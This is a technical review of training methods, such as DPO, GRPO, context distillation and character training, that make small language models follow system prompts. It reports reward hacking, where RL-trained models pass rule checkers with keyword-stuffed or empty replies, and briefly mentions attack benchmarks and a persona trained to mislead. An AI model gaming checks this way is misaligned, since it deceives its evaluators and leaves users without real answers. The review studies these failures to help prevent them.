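Training on the supervised examples more than halved Llama 3.1 8B's score on the distractors, which test whether a model stays on task. The new examples evidently overwrote part of what Meta's tuning had taught the model. Part of the reason may be that only about 20,000 of the 151,000 examples are conversations with several turns, while half of the distractor cases have several turns.

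DPO more than reversed this loss. DPO alone was also the best option for the handwritten cases and distractors, but it made the model worse at TensorTrust. A developer mainly concerned about an assistant drifting off task could therefore try DPO alone, but one who expects users to attack the rules needs both stages. With both, the 8B model beat GPT-4o mini on all five tests, and the 3B model roughly matched it on four and did much better on distractors. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 68 to 66 for the 8B model and from 60 to 59 for the 3B model.

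Mu and colleagues also tried two less useful alternatives. SimPO, a preference method that needs no frozen copy of the model, was unstable at DPO's learning rate and gave much smaller gains at a lower one. Labelling every token with the role of its message produced small, inconsistent improvements and prevented them from running the models with standard fast software.

### How many examples, and which ones

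*DecIF* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more training examples keep helping. In its method, a large model generates the training data. The model first lists subjects such as sport, then requests such as writing sports news, then specific situations with rules about style, format or length. Next, it fixes any contradictions between the rules. Finally, it writes a response, turns the instruction into yes-or-no questions and discards the response unless every answer is yes.

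They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results and compared it with versions trained on other collections. The IFEval scores are strict and response-level. FollowBench uses a model as the judge and includes rules that a short program can't check.

| Training data | Examples | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (users' chats with GPT-4) | 10,000 | 39.0 | 40.5 |
| DecIF | 10,000 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
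| DecIF | 30,000 | 71.7 | 49.3 |
| DecIF, written by Qwen3 32B instead of Llama 3.1 70B | 30,000 | 69.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraIF | 181,000 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

On IFEval, the choice of examples mattered much more than their number. The model scored 7 points higher when trained on 10,000 DecIF examples than when trained on 181,000 UltraIF examples. But the UltraIF version did better on FollowBench, so quantity or variety may matter more for rules that take judgement. Among the DecIF versions, using a different model to write the data improved the FollowBench score the most.

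Hui and colleagues also varied the number of DecIF examples from 10,000 to 90,000. Scores on IFEval and two similar tests rose at first and then levelled off or fell, while FollowBench scores kept rising. They judged 30,000 the best compromise and suggested that larger sets made the model overfit to rules that a program can check. With 30,000 examples, discarding bad responses raised the IFEval score by about 3 points.

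In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) found that most of a training set can make a model worse. They scored each example by how much placing it in the prompt helped the model predict the responses to related examples. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on only the top-scoring tenth, leaving out near-duplicates.

A model judge compared the answers of models trained on selected subsets of the data with those of a model trained on the full set. With Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained on a tenth of the data won more often than it lost, by 21.5% of the test questions for one collection and 16.9% for another. Four other ways of selecting a tenth also produced better results than the full set. On one collection, the benefit peaked at 15% of the data and then declined slightly.

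The hardest training examples are not necessarily the most useful. In one collection, 10% of the hardest tenth were also in the most useful tenth, as expected by chance.

Training on the full set worked better in some areas. Llama 3.1 8B solved 55% of school arithmetic problems after training on all of one collection and 53% after training on the selected tenth. In a medical experiment, training on the full set gave a score of 71% on one test of medical knowledge, and training on a selected 30% gave 65%.

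The two studies' results on the quantity of training data probably don't conflict, because the extra examples differed. Hui and colleagues added newly written situations, which increased variety. Han and Huang started from existing collections and found that, after the best examples, the rest mostly repeated what the model had learned or added errors. The studies also used different tests. Neither tested system prompts, and Han and Huang's main results don't include checkable rules, so their work doesn't justify training on only a tenth of a system-prompt dataset.

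Mu and colleagues tested system prompts with only one size of dataset. Its 1,850 varied system prompts, together with other data, were enough for large gains, but they didn't test whether 200 would have been enough or 10,000 would have been better. A developer with a limited budget would do better to add new system prompts, and questions whose answers depend on them, than to add more questions under the same few prompts.

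### Rewarding replies that pass a check

The programs that check rules in a test can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write example responses. Pyatkin and colleagues used this method on several small models:

1. Take an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, and attach up to six rules that don't contradict each other.
2. Have the model write 16 replies.
3. Run a program on each reply and add up the rewards for the rules it follows.
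4. Compare each reply's reward with the average for the 16, then make the above-average replies more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Say a request has five equally weighted rules and the replies follow three on average. A reply that follows four becomes more likely, and one that follows two becomes less likely. If all 16 replies follow the same number of rules, the model learns nothing from that request, so the rules have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes.

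Training took about a day on eight data-centre graphics cards, and most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The rules came from IFEval, which has 25 kinds, and IFTrain, which adds 29 new ones. IFBench's rules appear in neither set, so its scores measure how well the training carries over to unfamiliar rules.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81 → 92 | 25 → 45 |
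| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75 → 89 | 31 → 46 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 62 → 75 | 17 → 45 |

All three models improved a lot on unfamiliar rules, though they still broke at least half of them. Tülu 3's compliance with IFBench's rules about words rose from 7% to 48%, but its compliance with the counting rules rose only from 45% to 53%. Models that started from pretraining alone and reasoned in writing before answering did better still, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both scoring about 54 on IFBench.

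Other experiments show how narrow the learning can be. IFEval scores were consistently lower when the limits in training didn't overlap with those in the test, for example "at most 30 sentences" in training and "at most 10" in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's limits worked at least as well as training on the test's exact range. Leaving out all length rules or all keyword rules clearly hurt performance, while leaving out rules about capital letters hardly mattered. Training with more rules per request also helped, even though the tests never use more than three.

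These results suggest that a developer should train on each kind of rule the product needs, with more varied numbers than the product uses.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. For DPO, they used the checking programs to sort replies from five other models into chosen and rejected. Starting from the version of Tülu 3 in the table, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3, and with only 300 prompts, chance could easily explain that gap. Both IFBench scores are well below the 45 in the table, which comes from the final training recipe. GRPO was therefore much better on familiar rules, but its advantage on unfamiliar ones is uncertain.

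DPO may have done worse here than in the experiments on system prompts because the pairs were easier. A pair needs one reply that follows every rule, and more than half of the replies that did so answered requests with a single rule. GRPO can also learn from a reply that follows four rules out of five.

The method has two limitations for system prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues put the rules in the user's message, and a model that learns to follow rules there doesn't always follow them in the system message. A developer could put some of the rules in the system message during training, but Pyatkin and colleagues didn't test this. They also left out contradictory rules, so the training can't teach the model which message takes precedence when the two conflict.

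None of these experiments used IH-Challenge, OpenAI's March 2026 dataset for teaching precedence, so they don't show whether it would help a small model.

### Replies that pass the check but ignore the question

A program that counts words doesn't check whether a reply makes sense, and a model trained with reinforcement learning can exploit this. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much a flower shop should reduce its prices to maximise profit. The rules require at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted sections. The trained model highlighted the keywords and repeated them over and over, without solving the problem.

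This also lowered Tülu 3's score from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares general answers with those of a reference model.

To fix this, they used a second model to rate the overall quality of replies. A reply that earned a reward for following rules gained an extra point if its quality rating was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, erasing most of the gain on unfamiliar rules.

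*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward partly on the content of the answer. In each training task, the model has to write a document on a given subject, usually with an outline. For example, a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. Programs check the language and count the uses of the word, and a model judge checks the history. Most of the reward comes from the rules and content requirements for individual sections, so a correctly formatted reply with no useful content earns little.

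Qwen2.5 7B was trained separately on the LIFT tasks and on IFTrain. With IFTrain, the median reply shrank from 114 words to about 29 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of replies scored highly despite having fewer than 30 words, and some consisted of empty headings or one phrase repeated many times. With the LIFT tasks, no reply that short scored highly. Training on a version of the LIFT tasks without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, also avoided the problem.

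The table shows scores after 180 steps, in percent. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are tests that neither training set resembles closely.

| Test | Before | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that only LIFT training improved the last two scores, but the gains were less than one point, and the training barely affected IFEval or IFBench. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding content prevents empty replies, but it gives little reason to expect better instruction following outside the kind of document the model practised on.

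The reward also depends on a lenient judge. People labelled 305 of its decisions and found that it had accepted 97% of the responses that met the requirement, but also 45 of the 78 that didn't. When it was shown the whole document instead of the relevant section, it accepted 68 of the 78. A developer who uses a judge as a reward should show it one requirement and the matching part of the reply, and should read a sample of high-scoring replies during training, because their length alone would have made the collapse with IFTrain obvious.

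### What training for reasoning does

Many small models now go through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models still follow instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three checkable rules, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas.

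| Model trained to reason | Followed every rule |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 17% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 41% |

The "Distill" models learned to reason by imitating responses from DeepSeek R1. The scores are much lower than the same model families get on ordinary requests, partly because long reasoning makes a rule harder to follow. Compliance was highest on the easiest problems. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

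Fu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in several ways to measure the effect of reasoning training. Before training, the 7B model followed every rule on 16% of problems. After it learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, this fell to 8%, while its average score on mathematics tests rose from 14% to 23%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage lowered compliance to 10% and raised the mathematics score to 28%. The 1.5B model's compliance started at 10% and changed by only a point or two, which could be due to chance.

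Fu and colleagues see a trade-off between intelligence and obedience. Another explanation is that training rewarded only the mathematics and not following the rules. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded rule following in models that also reasoned in writing, and those models did best on unfamiliar rules. Reasoning and instruction following can therefore improve together when training rewards both.

The length of the reasoning probably also matters, because longer reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues repeated the rules at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer. Compliance rose from 17% to 22% for the 1.5B DeepSeek model and from 44% to 59% for Qwen3 32B. But correct solutions fell from 32% to 22% for the small model and from 70% to 64% for the large one, so repeating the rules is a poor choice for a small model used mainly to solve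 problems.

### Size or data

Size helps when everything else is similar. When all three models were trained on the same data, Llama 3 8B beat Llama 3.2 3B on all five of Mu and colleagues' tests, by 2 to 15 points. But the 3B model beat OLMo 2 7B on four of the five, so the choice of starting model can matter more than a doubling in size.

Training data often matters more than model size. After supervised training and DPO, the released 3B Llama model scored 10 to 22 points higher on each test than the released 8B model without that training. With both stages of training, the 8B model beat the far larger DeepSeek R1 on every test. On MathIF, Qwen3 4B did slightly better than a 70B model that had learned to reason by imitation.

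These gains are largest on behaviour that the training covers. Training on the LIFT tasks raised Qwen2.5 7B to 82% on LIFT's own benchmark, about the same as a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. On the four other tests, the same training added at most 1.1 points. A developer training a small model therefore needs examples of the kinds of instruction the product will use, which general instruction data may not cover.

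## Choosing between a system prompt and fine-tuning

A developer who wants the same behaviour in every conversation can state it in the system prompt or train the model until the behaviour becomes its default. The training in the previous section taught models to follow any system prompt. Training a model in a single behaviour is a smaller job and removes the need for the instruction. Whether this training is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the prompt already works and how often the desired behaviour will change.

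### Training a small addition to the model

Adjusting every parameter of a model takes far more memory than running it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual cheaper method, freezes the model's weight matrices, which are the grids of parameters in each layer, and trains a small addition to some of them:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Suppose the original matrix W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, or 9 million numbers. B has 3,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 3,000 columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The constant α scales this product, which is added to W. With r = 16, A and B have 96,000 numbers in total, about 1% as many as W.

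The trained addition, called an adapter, is a separate file. The developer can remove it to get the original model back, or load different adapters onto one model for different jobs. An adapter works only with the model it was made for.

### Context distillation

In context distillation, the developer collects realistic user messages, generates a reply to each with a working prompt present, and trains the model to give the same replies without the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early source for the method, gives two reasons to use it: a permanent prompt takes up limited input space and, unless the software handles it specially, wastes computation and memory. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) showed that a developer can later overwrite old instructions by distilling new ones.

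A newer version comes from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (not the group behind MulDimIF). The model in training, the student, writes its own replies without the prompt. A teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, processes those replies with the prompt present. Training then reduces the difference between their predictions:

loss = average over the reply's tokens of Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

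The sum runs over possible next tokens v. The student's probability p(v) depends on the user's message and the reply so far, and the teacher's probability q(v) also depends on the system prompt. In the earlier "Answer only in French" example, the French word had a probability of 5% without the system prompt and 40% with it. The loss for that token is 0.05 log(0.05/0.40) + 0.95 log(0.95/0.60), or about 0.33. It falls to zero when the student gives the French word a probability of 40% without the system prompt.

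Zero loss means that the fine-tuned model matches the prompted model, including its failures. If the prompt works only 40% of the time, a faithful copy of the prompted model won't be reliable. A developer can have the teacher write the replies and discard those that break the rule, or use a larger model as the teacher.

The table shows accuracy in percent on medical questions and on a safety task that is mostly recognising hate speech. The fourth column gives results for the older method, which trains on the teacher's replies.

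| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled from teacher's replies | Distilled from student's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
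| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The distilled models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it, probably because their training included many questions from the same task. With 500 test questions per task, most of the gaps between the two distillation methods could be due to chance. The tests also measure correct answers rather than instruction following, so they show that training can give a small model the benefit of a prompt, but not that the model will follow a rule.

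The teacher should stay frozen. On the medical task, Qwen2.5 3B reached 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% when the teacher changed along with the student.

### A spoken tone in a 1B model

*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) is the most direct comparison of prompting and training for a style. Marquardt and Brule wanted Llama 3.2 1B, a 2024 model, to give answers that would sound natural when a voice assistant read them aloud.

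A larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then rewrote the answers in a conversational tone. A program kept only rewrites that scored at least 75 for Flesch reading ease:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In the test, a reply counted as conversational if it scored at least 60. A reply averaging 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 65 and passes. With the same sentence length but 1.7 syllables per word, it scores 48 and fails.

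| Model | With a detailed prompt | After training on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 97.6% |

The trained models still had a short system prompt with an instruction to use a conversational tone, so the comparison is between training plus a short prompt and a longer prompt alone.

The gap is too large to be chance, but it overstates how poorly prompting controls tone. In one example, the prompted GPT-4o mini explained a software tool in three short, clear sentences but scored only 34, because the explanation needed words such as "automates" and "efficiency". The training data had already passed a check using the same formula as the test, while the prompted models had to aim for a score they can't easily calculate. Their prompt also contained no example replies, which might have helped. Restack, which sells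 software for deploying custom models, sponsored the study and employs both its authors.

The best settings reached 95% with only 100 fine-tuning examples, the result highlighted in the abstract. But only 3 of the 18 settings tried on the 1B model passed 90% with that few, compared with 11 of the 18 with 1,000 examples. A developer should plan for about 1,000 examples and expect to try several learning rates.

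Marquardt and Brule also measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the expected answer, to check that the content had not suffered. Similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.86. A reply with one wrong date could still score well, so a shop or a clinic would have to check facts separately.

### Keeping a character under pressure

A trained style is useful only if it lasts through a conversation. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested this with 11 personas, from humorous and loving to sarcastic and deliberately harmful, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their method has three steps:

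1. **Write a description.** About ten first-person statements define each persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. **Distil it.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers messages with the description in its system prompt. The small model answers them without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own.
3. **Train on introspection.** The distilled model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts adds detail that the description left out.

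The result was compared with a system prompt, with the distillation step alone, and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations while it writes. The test applied pressure by adding a line such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only" to the user's message. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply.

System prompts were brittle, and the models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training had the highest average, and the full method beat distillation alone.

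In a second test, the untrained model gave the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and a trained model continued. The first two rows below give the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means it identified every persona correctly. The other rows show how often a model judge found the fully trained model's reply more coherent than the alternative.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
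| Second reply in character, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Second reply in character, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the preferred replies for training, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own. For Gemma, fine-tuning's advantage over a system prompt is small enough that it could be due to chance.

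Developers don't always want a model that resists pressure, either. One of the lines added in this test was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style". A customer might reasonably ask for that, but a model that complied would have failed the test.

The trained models mostly kept their general abilities. Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss except with the harmful persona, whose description includes an instruction to give misleading answers. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 47% with both benevolent personas they tested, and Llama's MMLU score fell by two or three points. They didn't test whether the trained models still followed other instructions.

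### The case for the prompt

A shop that extends its returns period can update its system prompt immediately. A company that serves fifty shops can give each one its own prompt on the same model, whereas fine-tuning a separate adapter for each would require fifty sets of examples and fifty rounds of testing. A manager or an auditor can also read a prompt and object to a sentence in it, but an adapter has no readable rules, and its training examples give only indirect evidence of what the model learned.

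A system prompt also doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it restores the model the developer tested before. Removing an adapter does the same, so this advantage is smaller than it was when fine-tuning meant changing the whole model. But an adapter is useless once the underlying model changes, as it will on Windows when Aion replaces Phi Silica. A prompt will still run on the new model, though it needs retesting.

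Prompting often works, too. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* ranks it below steering and training in both effect and effort, and says it "gets shockingly far" but isn't stable. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an agent that prefers modest, reliable payments to long-shot gambles. All four models they tested, including Qwen3.5 9B, readily followed the descriptions as system prompts. When they trained the same descriptions into the models by context distillation, both Gemma 4 models roughly matched their prompted teachers on the main test, but both Qwen models fell well short. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, likewise found Qwen's built-in personality harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's.

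A readable system prompt is less useful, however, if the model doesn't follow it. An auditor who reads "Never promise a refund" learns what the developer wanted, but has to test the model to find out whether it still promises customers refunds.

### The case for training, and its risks

Fine-tuning is most attractive for behaviour that applies to every reply, stays the same for months and is hard to get by prompting, as is true of many requirements of tone and format. The smallest models benefit most, since they follow long prompts worst and have the least room for them. Saving tokens is a weaker reason to fine-tune when the prompt is short, because software can store the processed prompt and reuse it.

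The amount of data needed for fine-tuning depends on the behaviour. A plain spoken style took 100 to 1,000 short examples. When Dhoot and colleagues trained the Gemma models to adopt a particular attitude to risk, the models' attitude barely changed until training had covered about 2 million tokens. Descriptions such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I start by...". Adding worked examples to the description usually made the result worse.

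One risk of fine-tuning is that the model learns the form of the examples rather than the behaviour. Dhoot and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on multiple-choice gambles. When they removed the options and asked the models to divide a budget freely, the models with ordinary training often answered in the layout of their training examples and staked everything on the gamble.

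Fine-tuning can also erase some of what a model learned from its maker's own tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 24 traits in Qwen3.5 9B after training aimed at other traits. The average changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the released model and its base version, which suggests that fine-tuning on almost anything partly undoes the original tuning. General tests may not show the damage. The models that Dhoot and colleagues trained stayed within 1.5 points of their starting scores on a broad knowledge test, yet all four developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

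Training a model to show one trait can also change its other traits. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) tested the published Qwen2.5 7B personas on each other's traits. The sarcastic version scored 140 points above the original model on harmfulness, while the version trained to be harmful scored 115 points above it. A sarcastic system prompt had no such effect. Prompts had somewhat larger side effects overall, but a developer can delete a prompt immediately. Mistakes in the training data can also affect more than the behaviour being trained. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, the model's answers about its own interests changed too.

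A prompt may not be enough to correct a trained behaviour. When *Side Effects of Character Training* combined three trained personas with three prompted ones, training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. Prompts also had little effect on the safety-tuned 8B model in the Harvard experiment.

Lambert sums up the work on personas by saying that character is easy to imprint but data that matches the intention is hard to make. For most developers, that means training examples should include cases where the behaviour is wrong, and someone should read a good sample of the examples.

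### A shop assistant with five rules

Suppose a shop runs its customer assistant on a 3-billion-parameter model and has five rules:

1. Write in a warm, plain, spoken style.
2. Customers can return goods within 30 days.
3. Help only with the shop's products and orders.
4. Never promise a refund.
5. Never reveal another customer's details.

The developer first removes every rule that ordinary code can enforce and puts the rest in the system prompt. The developer then tests each remaining rule on about 200 messages, with and without the sentence that states it. Fine-tuning is for rules that fail this test and are unlikely to change soon. The thresholds below are examples, and developers should set their own according to the harm a failure would do.

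| Rule | Where it goes | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken style | Training | The prompt alone comes within 5 points of the trained model |
| 30-day returns | Prompt | The model gives the wrong period in more than 1% of replies |
| Shop matters only | Prompt at first | It answers more than 10% of off-topic requests |
| No refund promises | Code | A promise gets past the check |
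| Customer privacy | Code | The assistant needs records from more than one customer |

**Privacy** is the easiest, because the application loads only the signed-in customer's records. If the shop later wants the assistant to handle gifts, a program should select the few fields that the buyer and the recipient may each see.

For **refunds**, a program decides from the order date and the item whether one is due, and the application displays that decision in fixed wording. The model could still write "You'll get your money back", so the application also checks its replies for such phrases and replaces any reply that contains one. If promises of refunds still reach test customers, the application should send all refund questions to the fixed text or a member of staff instead of the model.

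The returns period belongs in the system prompt because it will change, perhaps before Christmas. A good way to test whether the model follows the prompt is to change the period from 30 days to 45 and ask about returns in many different ways. If the model keeps answering 30, a common period that may be its default, the application can insert the current figure next to the customer's question or show it in fixed text. Fine-tuning would be the wrong remedy because it would tie the model to one number.

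**Staying on topic** is worth prompting for first, though a 3B model may well fail, as Llama 3.2 3B often did in tests by Mu and colleagues. If the shop's model fails, the developer can train it with DPO, which helped in those tests. At least half of the training messages should be legitimate shop questions, including some that sound off topic, such as whether a kettle is safe to use on a boat. If the trained model then refuses to help more than about 2% of real customers, the shop is better off with an assistant that sometimes goes off topic.

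The style is the best candidate for training, because it applies to nearly every reply and the shop has no plans to change it. The developer could take 1,000 customer messages, generate replies with the style instruction in the prompt, discard the poor ones and train an adapter on the rest with that instruction removed. The other rules should stay in the system prompt during training, and the returns period should vary between examples. Otherwise the model may learn a fixed period such as "30 days" along with the tone. Some examples should need a different tone, such as a reply to a customer whose kettle has burned a child.

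The trained model then has to beat the original model with its best prompt on new messages that people have judged for tone. The developer should also rerun the tests for the other four rules. If the adapter makes the assistant friendlier but worse at staying on topic or giving the right returns period, the shop should leave the adapter out and accept a stiffer tone.
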